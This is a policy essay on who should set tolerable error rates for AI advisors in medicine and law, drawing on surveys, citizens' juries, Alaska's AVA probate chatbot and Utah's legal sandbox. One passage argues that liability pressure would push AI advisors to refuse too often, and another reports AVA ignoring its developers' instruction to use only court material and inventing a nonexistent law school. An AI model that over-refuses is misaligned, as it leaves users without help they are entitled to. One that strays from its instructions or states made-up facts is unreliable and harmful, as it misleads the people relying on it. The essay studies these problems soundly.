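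Other insurers are withdrawing. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude losses from generative AI from general business liability policies. Insurers mainly fear that many losses will occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 because of its AI advisor. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $13 million. If all the firms use the same underlying model and the losses come from a single bad update that harms all their customers, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the others.

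Supporters of the market can reasonably see an insurance exclusion as information, because firms should perhaps not take a risk that insurers refuse to cover at any price. A cautious firm may then drop the advisor, but a reckless one will keep offering it uninsured. If the reckless firm causes more harm than the firm is worth, its victims will win judgments that it can't pay. Its owners can lose no more than the company, so damages beyond that amount don't make them more careful.

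### Hidden errors, small losses and slow courts

Competition works best on faults that customers notice. A person who buys a bad kettle soon finds out, but a carer whom an AI advisor wrongly steers away from claiming Guardian's Allowance may never find out, and may recommend the advisor to friends because it was quick and polite. An advisor whose errors are hard to notice can therefore outsell one that tells users when its answers are uncertain. The buyer is also often not the person harmed, as when a hospital chooses software whose mistakes hurt its patients.

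Independent testing is the natural reply, and Artificial Analysis shows that a private firm can do it. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers trained their models on the published ones. Hospitals, law firms and insurers can pay for tests on their own kinds of question, and individuals benefit when they use the same product. The reply is weaker for people whose questions no large buyer shares, because nobody with a big budget is likely to pay for a test of questions about, for example, an obscure allowance for bereaved children. Even a well-informed buyer can choose only from what is on sale, and when Artificial Analysis tested Carbon, Google had released it only to selected users.

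Liability alone would also push advisors to refuse too often, because a patient can sue over a wrong answer but will find it very hard to sue over a refusal, even if the chatbot said "please consult a doctor" to someone who had no doctor. Competition pushes the other way, because users tend to leave a chatbot that keeps refusing. The two pressures may partly cancel out, but nothing guarantees that they will balance at the threshold that serves users best.

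Many losses are too small for anyone to sue over. Moffatt claimed C$880 through a cheap tribunal that requires no lawyer, and few places have one as convenient. If a wrong answer costs each of a million people $40, the total harm is $40 million, but probably almost no one will sue. Class actions, in which many people sue together, are meant for this situation. They work well when a company gave everyone the same wrong deadline, but poorly when every user asked a different question and saw a different answer.

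Courts could also raise damages to make up for the victims who never sue. If one victim in a hundred recovers, a payment of $50,000 for each $500 loss would restore the developer's reason to buy the 5-cent check. American courts can award punitive damages, but usually only for conduct much worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. With punitive damages at nine times the loss, a victim who lost $500 would receive $5,000 in total, a tenth of the amount needed. Public enforcers can act for people with small losses, as Texas and the FTC did, but Texas obtained no money and the FTC obtained $193,000.

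Courts are also slow. Moffatt waited fifteen months from the chatbot's reply to the decision. Walters sued in 2023 and lost in 2025, after OpenAI had replaced the model that generated the false accusation. Defenders of the courts answer that a ruling's principle still applies after the product is replaced, so a company that has read *Moffatt* will check its chatbot's answers about refunds without waiting for a lawsuit. That is probably right for clear mistakes about a company's own rules, but it is less help to a developer who wants to know how high a model's confidence must be before it comments on a drug dose. Until judges have decided several such cases, neither the developer nor its insurer can estimate *L* reliably.

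## The case for letting the people affected decide

The people who act on an AI advisor's answers suffer most of the harm from wrong ones, and they disagree about which errors are worse. A wrong answer about a rent deposit is a nuisance for a tenant with savings but may leave another tenant with nowhere to live. A court applying Hand's formula estimates the loss from outside, after it has happened. People who want patients, clients and claimants to set the tolerable error rate think those affected should estimate the loss themselves beforehand, because they know what it would mean to them and nobody has a better right to accept the risk.

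Some people already make part of this choice when they decide whether to consult a chatbot. According to King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, 15% of the UK public have used one for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another National Health Service (NHS) provider. About a fifth of those who use chatbots this way say that a chatbot's advice put them off seeking professional advice. They did not choose how sure the chatbot had to be before it answered, and few can have known how often it was wrong.

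There are three main ways to give people more say. Each person can choose an error limit for their own case, which is the only option that lets two people have different limits. A cross-section of the public can say in a survey how many errors they would accept. A small panel can study the evidence for several days and recommend a limit for everybody.

### A threshold for each patient

Programmers often set the threshold at which a diagnostic system recommends further investigation, and the doctor may see neither the threshold nor the system's calculated probability of disease, according to Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022). The ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues in philosophy and medical imaging argued in 2022 that the threshold should follow the patient's values instead. Before a scan, the patient would fill in a short questionnaire, with questions such as whether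 they would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. The doctor would then see the probability and decide with the patient's answers in mind.

Suppose that Ana and Ruth each have a spot on a scan, and that a calibrated system gives each a 30% chance of cancer. The next step is an operation. Ana's mother died of a cancer that doctors found late, and Ana thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unneeded operation. Ruth is 84 and has a weak heart, and she thinks the two errors are equally bad. If a missed cancer is *m* times as bad as an unneeded operation, operating is the better choice when *p* × *m* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means

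*p* > 1 / (1 + *m*).

Ana's threshold is therefore 10% and Ruth's is 50%. At 30%, the right advice is for Ana to have the operation and for Ruth to wait. A fixed threshold of 25% would send both to surgery. By Ruth's own weighing of the harms, that would more than double her expected harm, from the equivalent of 0.3 unneeded operations to 0.7.

The formula also shows how hard it is to turn values into a setting. Stanford HAI suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. That setting makes sense only if an unneeded operation is at least nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and very few patients would agree to that if a doctor put it that way. The figure is only an illustration, but a real questionnaire could easily produce a similar mismatch, because answers depend on how the questions are worded. Some patients also have no settled preference, and Creel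 and colleagues accept that these patients need a default threshold, which somebody else has to choose. If most patients skip the questionnaire, whoever chooses the default sets the limit for all of them.

Chatbots could offer personal settings too, using models like the one that He and colleagues trained. A parent asking about a dose could demand 99% accuracy, and a solicitor looking for arguments could ask for 50%. But a personal setting relies on the confidence that the system reports, which can be wrong. If Ana has a cancer that was rare in the scanning system's training data, and the system gives it a 3% chance of being cancer, the system will clear her despite her cautious threshold. He and colleagues' model fell well short of its target on obscure facts, so the parent who demands 99% may get much less.

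One person's choice of threshold can also harm others. Suppose a hospital has room for 50 more biopsies this month. Giving them to anxious patients with a 2% chance of cancer will find about one cancer, while giving them to patients with a 15% chance will find seven or eight. A litigant who accepts very doubtful legal advice may bring a weak claim to a busy court, and the other side will have to pay to answer it. Personal thresholds therefore work best when the person choosing bears nearly all the consequences, as Ruth does when she decides against surgery.

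### How many errors Germans would accept

A limit that applies to everyone needs to reflect a wider range of opinion. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) report a survey of 3,086 people, representative of the adult population of Germany. The survey covered predictions about people rather than advice to them: whether a borrower would default, whether an offender would reoffend, whether an applicant suited a job, and whether an insured person lived healthily.

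For the credit prediction, interviewers asked respondents aloud to imagine 100 people who were actually insolvent. They asked how many of them Schufa, a German credit agency, would mistakenly rate as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. They then asked the same two questions about solvent people whom Schufa rated insolvent. For the other three predictions, interviewers asked a random half of the respondents about a computer program and the rest about a human expert, such as a personnel manager.

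On average, respondents thought that about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, but they would accept an error rate of only 5% to 7%. The gap between the estimated and accepted rates was 14 percentage points for credit scoring, 16 or 17 for jobs and healthy living, and 18 to 21 for reoffending. Real systems make far more errors than respondents would accept. If misses and false alarms are equally common, Schufa's published accuracy corresponds to an error rate of about 19%. The figure for COMPAS, the American program in the question about reoffending, is about 32%. Respondents underestimated the error rate of COMPAS in 61% of cases and that of Schufa in 45.5%.

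A government that made these answers law would have to switch off both systems. Handing the decisions back to people might not help, because respondents expected human experts to be wrong about as often as the algorithms, and Rebitschek and colleagues cite earlier research that mostly supports this expectation. Respondents also did not consistently tolerate more errors from one than from the other. Those over 29 would accept one or two more errors in 100 from a human, while younger respondents would accept about four more from an algorithm.

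Tolerance for errors varied with people's circumstances, much as supporters of this view would expect. Respondents who had been out of work in the previous ten years were more willing to accept a hiring program that passed unsuitable applicants, an error that might get them a job. People with higher incomes accepted fewer credit errors of both kinds, and older people were less willing to have suitable applicants overlooked. These effects were small. Respondents who expected more errors also tended to accept more, so their answers probably reflect, in part, what they thought was normal.

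The answers on credit suggest that the question format matters too. Only about 21 in 1,000 German consumers default in a year. At the error rates respondents accepted, a system would miss one of the 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979, so about three in four people it flagged would be creditworthy. Respondents accepted more false alarms than misses, even though most of them could be hurt only by a false alarm. Rebitschek and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that people fear harm to the economy more than harm to themselves. Respondents may also not have realized how rare insolvency is, because the question asked about 100 insolvent people.

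Respondents could also ask for few misses and few false alarms at once, since the interviewers never told them that reducing one usually increases the other. The people affected by a prediction also have opposing interests. An offender who will reoffend gains from a miss, the next victim suffers from it, and an offender who would have stayed out of trouble fears a false alarm. Someone has to decide whose answers count before using a survey to set a limit. Researchers in Sweden and Denmark have asked about medical AI more directly, but surveys on medical AI face the same problem.

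People seem less demanding when a question states what they would have to give up. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey that asked 8,000 people in the UK to choose between pairs of aims. In one pair, 45% chose getting health advice as quickly as possible over always getting it from a person. Respondents were still cautious where safety was at stake, and 70% put human checks on an AI's output ahead of quick test results.

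### Two English citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives a small cross-section of the public time to hear experts, question them and agree on recommendations. Its supporters say these represent what the wider public would recommend if everyone could study the issue (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*).

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that considered whether AI should explain its decisions if that made them less accurate. The juries, each of 18 people, met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England, including in how comfortable they were with automated decisions, and paid each juror £500. The jurors heard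 witnesses, discussed four uses of AI in small groups and then voted in secret for one of three invented systems. The table combines the votes of both juries.

| Use | Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
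| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Judging offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". For jobs and criminal justice, many wanted explanations so that applicants and offenders could do better next time and people could spot biased data. The same jurors therefore tolerated more errors in some tasks than in others, for reasons a single limit would not reflect. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, drew on the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

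The choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes. On the medical uses, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker at a stroke charity. On the other uses, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would operate the systems, but not from job applicants or offenders. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, despite having the same materials and witnesses. Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. A limit set by one jury of this size could depend a good deal on who served on it.

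### Whether informed panels give more workable answers

Supporters of juries say that informed people stop asking for the impossible. The English jurors made choices that a hospital could act on, if such systems existed. But the organisers had asked them to choose among three systems with fixed levels of accuracy, whereas the Germans could name any number. The jurors' answers may have been workable simply because the question offered set options, which is how Fischhoff and colleagues would advise asking it.

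In the Health Foundation's survey, people split 50–50 between accuracy and explanation. Among the English jurors, 86% chose the most accurate system for strokes and 92% chose it for kidneys. Five days of evidence may have moved the jurors towards accuracy, but the survey also asked about health care in general, while the jurors had a dying patient in mind. The jurors voted on each use only after hearing the witnesses, so nobody knows how they would have voted before.

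Newer panels give mixed evidence. In March and April 2026, 78 people took part in workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff on how to regulate medical AI. Accuracy was their highest priority, and they generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. A regulator could test a tool against that standard. Participants also accepted lighter rules for administrative tools than for diagnosis. But in discussions reported in *Community perspectives on health AI*, one participant wanted to "really make sure that there [are] no mistakes" before anyone used AI in health care, which suggests that some people still want perfection after deliberating.

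Other panels have said more about who should control AI than about how often it may be wrong. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that an Irish jury of 24 called for strong legislation and wanted AI always to work alongside humans. An Australian jury asked for an independently governed charter for AI in health care. These requests are sensible, but a developer could not derive a tolerable error rate from them.

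Panels seem better than individual patients at considering how a decision affects other people. Jurors have a reason to think about the biopsy queue that a patient filling in a questionnaire does not. In *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, jurors considered the health service's funding and capacity, as well as the effects on different groups. Three juries described in *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* accepted in principle that estimates of risk could help decide who is screened for cancer. One juror added that people outside the criteria should still be able to get a test if they had a genuine cause for concern.

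A panel's recommendation has no force unless an authority adopts it. The British workshops informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA. In September 2026 the commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and that monitoring continue for as long as they are in use (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The regulator and the government still have to decide what to do with this advice. In practice, a panel helps inform a public limit, which is also the role Levy and Perl give it in their call for public deliberation.

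Panels can also outvote the people with most to lose. The commission held separate focus groups with young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. Its *Research Engagement Report* records that the people with learning disabilities wanted a much stricter limit on errors and ruled out some high-stakes uses. Only six people with learning disabilities took part, so their views may not be typical. But a panel of 78 that mirrored the population would include only one or two, since roughly 2% of people in Britain have a learning disability. One remedy is to combine a panel with individual choice. A panel that knew how many biopsies a hospital could perform might set a default threshold of 25% and let patients choose anything from 10% to 50%, a range just wide enough for both Ana and Ruth.

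## Compared with what: perfection, a professional or no help

Most participants in the British workshops on medical AI compared it with a clinician, and one compared it with perfection, so they could have disagreed about the limit even if they had agreed on who should set it. Someone who can't get an appointment might reasonably compare it with having no help.

The tolerable error rate for an AI advisor depends on what the advisor is compared with. Suppose that people who fill in court forms by themselves choose the wrong form 40% of the time, and that people who ask a court employee end up with the wrong one 2% of the time. The tolerable rate is then 0% if the standard is perfection, 2% if it is the employee and 40% if it is no help. An AI advisor that is wrong 10% of the time would fail the first two standards, but for people who have nobody to ask, it would prevent 30 mistakes per 100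 people.

Much of the dispute about who should decide comes from people comparing AI advisors with different alternatives. Professional bodies compare an AI advisor with a competent practitioner, and the FDA is considering a comparison with the median clinician. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight is probably comparing it with waiting until morning or never asking anyone.

### Chest pain in Sweden

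The clearest figures on the comparison with a professional come from a Swedish survey by Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), reported in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. In 2025 they mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, it gave the accuracy of the people who do it now and asked how many cases, at most, an AI should be allowed to miss and how many it should be allowed to refer needlessly.

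These are the results for chest pain, with an invented AI in the last row:

| | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | Needless referrals, out of 100 patients who need none |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84 | 66 |
| AI that physicians would accept | 95 | 50 |
| AI that the public would accept | 100 | 50 |
| Invented AI | 90 | 60 |

The public's figure of 100 is presumably a median, since an average of 100 would require every respondent to allow no misses. If so, at least half of the public respondents wanted an AI that never misses an emergency. Both groups also required AI to beat humans in the other two tasks. The University of Gothenburg reports that few respondents had high trust in AI, which may have led some to ask for a safety margin.

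Demanding 100% sensitivity conflicts with demanding fewer needless referrals. The last few emergencies look the most like indigestion or a pulled muscle, so to catch them an AI has to lower its cut-off for referral, and it then refers more patients who have only those conditions. Suppose that the risk scores of emergencies and of other patients form two bell curves of equal width. An AI that just met the physicians' standard, catching 95% of emergencies and needlessly referring 50% of other patients, would have to refer about 75% of those other patients to catch 99% of emergencies, and about 93% to catch 99.9%. To be sure of catching every emergency, it would have to refer everybody. An AI that separates the two groups better would make fewer needless referrals for each extra emergency caught, but as long as the groups overlap at all, catching the last one would still require many. By the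 rule of three, no test could confirm perfect sensitivity either.

An AI could meet the physicians' limit, but enforcing that limit would also leave some patients worse off. The invented AI in the table is better than the nurse on both counts. It would catch six more emergencies in every 100 and spare six more healthier patients in every 100 a needless referral. Both groups would still reject it. A hospital that followed their answers would keep the nurse and send home the six emergency patients the AI would have caught. Respondents may not have intended this, since they were stating what they would require of an AI and nobody asked them to choose between an imperfect one and the nurse.

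The physicians and the public gave the same limit for needless referrals, and their limits for missed emergencies differed by 5 in 100. Both groups' limits were further from the nurse's actual performance than from each other. For this task at least, whether doctors or patients set the limit matters less than whether the AI has to outperform the nurse or only match her.

### Whether people are stricter with AI than with humans

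These answers don't establish a double standard, because Arvidsson and colleagues compared what people require of AI with what nurses achieve, and many respondents might also want nurses to catch 95 emergencies. Radiology staff in Copenhagen set a standard for both humans and AI. On the first day that Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital used an AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, the AI got the first patient wrong. The team had prepared for almost a year, and was surprised by how sceptical it became after a single error. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the poll the team then held at a morning conference, which asked how often human readers may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often an AI may. The 44 people counted accepted an average error rate of 11.3%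 from humans and 6.8% from AI.

In an earlier comparison with experts, human readers misread 10% to 14% of knees and this AI misread 13%. A department that enforced the 6.8% limit would have switched off the AI and gone back to people who were wrong about as often.

The poll is weak evidence of a general attitude. Its respondents all came from one department with a lot of AI training, and they included secretaries and administrative staff as well as radiologists. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one outlier, who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. With that person included, the gap shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests it would no longer be statistically significant.

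The much larger German survey of predictions about credit, jobs and reoffending found no consistent double standard. The method may explain part of the difference. The Copenhagen staff answered the two questions one after the other, which tends to encourage people to draw a distinction, while the German interviewers mostly asked different people about humans and computers. People may also be stricter about diagnosis than about credit scoring.

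*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) found that specialists in Australia and New Zealand wanted different standards for different uses of AI. The survey, conducted in 2019, covered eye specialists, skin specialists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. Of the 632 who completed it, 64.1% said that an AI used to screen for disease should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% said the same of an AI that helps a specialist make a diagnosis. Between 19% and 31%, depending on the specialty, wanted the diagnostic AI to outperform even the best specialist. At most about one in five members of each professional college replied, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

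The specialists set a stricter standard for AI aids than for AI screening, seemingly because they compared the aids with themselves and screening partly with no help. A specialist already has his or her own judgement, so an aid that is worse than the specialist adds little. Many of the people who would use a screening service have no specialist nearby, and the respondents ranked better access to screening as the greatest benefit of AI. Their stricter standard for aids is still surprising in one respect, because a specialist can catch an aid's mistakes, whereas a screening programme may have nobody on hand who can.

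Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, found the same pattern among 122 Australian dermatologists in 2024. For help with diagnosis, 52% wanted AI to equal or beat the best dermatologist. For melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers, 38% wanted the same, and 32% would accept an AI only as good as the average dermatologist, or even the worst. The diagnosis figure was 63% in 2019, but the samples are too small to show whether opinion changed.

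Patients can be stricter still. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI was reading mammograms alongside two radiologists in a trial. The women forgave a radiologist for missing a cancer much more readily than they forgave AI, because they felt that making mistakes is human. Most expected technology in health care to make no mistakes, and one said that "it should be a hundred percent". A few thought that neither humans nor AI could always be right. The women also preferred extra callbacks to missed cancers. When the interviewer explained that a more sensitive AI would worry more healthy women, they accepted the trade-off, unlike the Swedish public. Only 16 of the 63 women invited took part, and most of them trusted the health service a great deal.

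### Reasons for a stricter standard

Two of the women argued that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day harms a few patients, but a faulty AI could make the same mistake systematically, with catastrophic results. An AI and a group of radiologists who each miss 10% of cancers will miss the same number on average, but a second opinion from the same AI won't catch its repeated mistakes. If two radiologists each miss 10% and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of cancers get past both, whereas two copies of the same AI would miss the same 10%. The AI's misses may also all fall on one kind of patient, such as women with dense breast tissue, which some of the women worried about.

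A shared fault is easier to repair, however. The AI in Copenhagen always gives the same answer to the same X-ray, so it never learns from a mistake by itself, but a corrected version would fix the fault for every patient at once, while retraining a radiologist helps only that radiologist's patients. The danger from shared faults is therefore greatest when nobody is looking for them, and pairing an AI with a human reader who makes different mistakes can reduce it. In the Stockholm trial of 55,581 women, an AI and one radiologist together found more cancers than two radiologists did, and called back fewer women. A stricter limit on the AI's own error rate would have been a cruder protection, and might have kept it out of the trial.

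Uncertainty about who is to blame is a second reason for strictness. Most of the women who discussed it held the radiologist responsible for a cancer that the AI missed, but one thought that even a radiologist's mistake might come from a flaw in the equipment. The specialists in the survey by Scheetz and colleagues ranked liability for machine errors among their greatest concerns. If nobody is clearly liable for an AI's errors, patients have reason to demand fewer of them. But a lower error rate would still leave the remaining victims with nobody to hold responsible, whereas a rule that names the responsible person, like the one that makes solicitors answer for Garfield's letters, would give them someone.

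Some margin is also reasonable because test results may not carry over to a new hospital. The margin should depend on how good the tests were and shrink as evidence from actual use comes in.

But people go without an AI's help until it qualifies for use. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a machine that is slightly worse than humans might be worth having if it relieves a shortage of radiologists. If the AI misdiagnoses 13% of knees and human readers misdiagnose 12%, giving the AI 1,000 knees adds 10 wrong diagnoses. At five minutes a knee, it also frees about 83 hours for more complicated scans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what radiologists would find in those hours, which an error rate for knees doesn't measure. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI need not have a lower acceptable error rate than humans if it keeps to reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments.

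### Alaska's attempt at 100%

Alaska's courts began by demanding perfection from the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot they worked on for more than a year to help people with probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (NBC News, 2026) quotes Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, as saying that "we need to be 100% accurate, and that's really difficult with this technology". Marz tells staff on other technology projects to release a basic version and improve it later, but people would act on what AVA told them about an estate, and a wrong or incomplete answer could greatly harm a family.

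The project was supposed to take three months but took well over a year. The developers had instructed AVA to use only the court's own material, but it used other information with every model they tried. When they asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school.

The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. People had to check every answer, which took so long that the team cut the list to 16. The shorter list included questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that users would probably ask often.

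The court's strict standard made each answer laborious to check, and after the cut the test was too small to show whether AVA met that standard. If an advisor answers 91 randomly drawn questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. With 16 questions, it could be as high as 17%, or one answer in six. AVA's questions also weren't a random sample. The developers had used the test results to improve its answers, so a good score on the same questions would show that the repairs had worked, but much less about questions that nobody had tried.

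The court originally wanted AVA to do what the human facilitators at its self-help centre do. Marz told NBC News that the team was no longer confident a chatbot could work that way, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The court released AVA in January 2026, according to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026), which is made with an association of court managers. In its guide, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the court warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells users to check each answer against the web pages it links to. AVA is now closer to a search tool for those pages than to a facilitator, so the natural comparison has changed from a facilitator to a grieving person who has to find the right page alone.

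No accuracy figures from AVA's first months of use appear to be public. The court keeps transcripts of the questions and answers, and says it may ask outside organisations to audit them and publish a report. Until such a report is published, outsiders can't tell whether the long delay produced a better advisor than an earlier release with the same warning would have been.

The developers of Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, reported 70% accuracy with an early OpenAI model and 90% with the next one, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. Accuracy reached 99% after they improved how the chatbot looks up documents, filtered its answers and had lawyers oversee them. One error they had to remove was the common local belief that private car sales are always final. At 99%, Beagle+ would still fail the standard that Marz first described, though it gives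 wrong answers a thirtieth as often as the first version did.

### When the alternative is no help

Many people who would use an AI legal advisor have no lawyer to compare it with. Alaska's chief justice told the legislature in February 2026 that at least one side has no lawyer in over 70% of the state's family law cases (Carney, 2026, *State of the Judiciary Address*). This is only a rough guide to unmet need, because some people choose to represent themselves and others get other help. But most of Alaska's 38 courthouses are not on the road system, so a chatbot available all night can reach people whom a self-help centre can't.

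People who argue from unmet need say that an advisor should be judged against what its users would otherwise have done. The difficulty is that some of them would have asked a professional. Let *x* be the share of users who would have done so, *e*ₚ the professional's error rate and *e*₀ the error rate of people on their own. If all users follow the advisor, it reduces the total number of errors when its own error rate is below

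*x* × *e*ₚ + (1 − *x*) × *e*₀.

With the invented figures for court forms, 2% and 40%, the limit is 21% if half of the users would have asked an employee, and about 6% if nine in ten would have. An advisor therefore has to be more accurate if it becomes popular with people who would otherwise have asked a professional. The King's College London survey found that chatbots do draw some people away from professionals.

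The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose that half of 1,000 users would otherwise have asked an employee and that the advisor is wrong 10% of the time. The 500 people with nobody else to ask make 50 mistakes instead of 200. The other 500 also make 50, but they would have made only 10 with the employee's help. The advisor prevents 110 mistakes overall, but the 40 people it newly harms could fairly say that somebody else received the benefit.

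### Counting harm per service in Utah

Utah has tried to measure harm while opening legal services to new providers. In August 2020 its Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms may offer legal services that the usual rules forbid. For example, the services may come from companies not owned by lawyers, or be provided by nonlawyers or software. One of the first firms the court approved used chatbots, among other methods, to give legal advice. Regulators compare the number of complaints with the number of services delivered.

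By July 2021, the firms had delivered over 3,000 services, with about one complaint per 1,000 services and one complaint of harm per 1,500. DeMeola (2021), in *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm*, took this as proof that the fears were unfounded. But the rate of harm was based on only two complaints, so the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 12,000.

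Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel's later report, *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (2025), counts 76,216 services up to January 2024 and 14 complaints. Nine alleged a harm that the sandbox tracks: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to use one's legal rights, or the purchase of a service that the client didn't need. That is one complaint of harm per 8,468 services. (The evaluation also gives a rate of 1 in 4,011 for all complaints, but 14 in 76,216 is 1 in 5,444.) The rate of harm complaints has fallen since 2021, but this doesn't necessarily mean that services became safer, because the new rate lies within the range that was plausible at the start.

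Complaints also undercount harm, because clients don't report errors they never discover. The nine complaints would represent 90 harmful services (about 0.1%) if one harmed client in ten complains, or 900 (about 1.2%) if one in a hundred does. The complaints don't show which estimate is closer. The sandbox's office also audited the quality of services, which would catch harm that clients overlook, but it did only three audits in the period, which found no material harm.

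Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered about four in five of the services, so the rate of 1 in 8,468 is also not an error rate for AI. Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically collects the same data about ordinary law firms, so the rate could be better or worse than what clients get from a traditional lawyer.

For the comparison with no help, Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2026) estimate in the final part of the evaluation that the sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for every dollar invested in its first three years. They call these figures plausible estimates because they had to use stand-ins, such as average service costs, for benefits that have no market price. All three work with IAALS, the University of Denver research institute that designed the model Utah largely adopted. They are frank about missing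 data in their reports, but an evaluator with no part in the design would be more convincing. The Utah Supreme Court will decide what to do with the sandbox when the pilot ends in 2027.

### Data that would settle the comparison

Nick Stiles, who administers Utah's appellate courts, told IAALS that the court collects data to regulate, not to study access to justice. That explains why it counts complaints but has little information about what clients would have done without the sandbox. Auditors could fill part of this gap by drawing 300 services at random from the sandbox and 300 from ordinary firms, then grading them without knowing which were which. If they found no harmful service in either group, they could be 95% confident that each group's rate was below about 1%, which can't be established from the complaint figures.

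For medical advisors, researchers could repeat the Swedish survey and ask a random half of the respondents what they would require of a nurse. They could also offer everyone a choice between the existing nurse and an AI that catches 90 emergencies and makes 60 needless referrals. The answers would show whether people hold AI to a higher standard or want better care from anyone.

Alaska is well placed to compare AVA with no help, because clerks see whether people file the right probate forms. AVA's transcripts can't easily be matched to cases, since the court tells users not to give their names. But the court could promote AVA at a randomly chosen half of its courthouses and compare how many filings the clerks have to send back. If clerks now return 20%, about 900 filings in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 15%. The court would need more in practice, because filings at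 the same courthouse tend to resemble each other. The result would reflect both the people AVA helped and those it led away from a facilitator, in their actual proportions.

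## Whether telling users the error rate makes it acceptable

When AVA fell short of 100% accuracy, Alaska's courts released it with a warning that it may make mistakes. Disclosure means telling users, before they rely on a system, that it makes mistakes or how often. This seems to avoid the dispute about who should set the tolerable error rate, because a developer could publish the system's actual rate and let each user decide whether to accept it.

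People who say that disclosure works may mean that users notice and understand the error rate, that they agree to use the system once they know the rate, that they get better at following its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, or that their agreement makes it fair for them to bear the harm from the remaining errors. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, since a patient could understand a 5% error rate, agree to it and then believe every answer.

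### Whether users notice and understand the rate

Users can't notice a warning that isn't there. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, drawn from common internet searches, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with one fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is shaky, but two of the four models from 2025 gave no disclaimers at all. Over the whole period, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and only 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines, where a wrong dose can poison someone.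 (The paper also gives a fall to 1.05% for medical images. Its own figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, between 26% and 69%, imply an average for 2025 of about 10%.)

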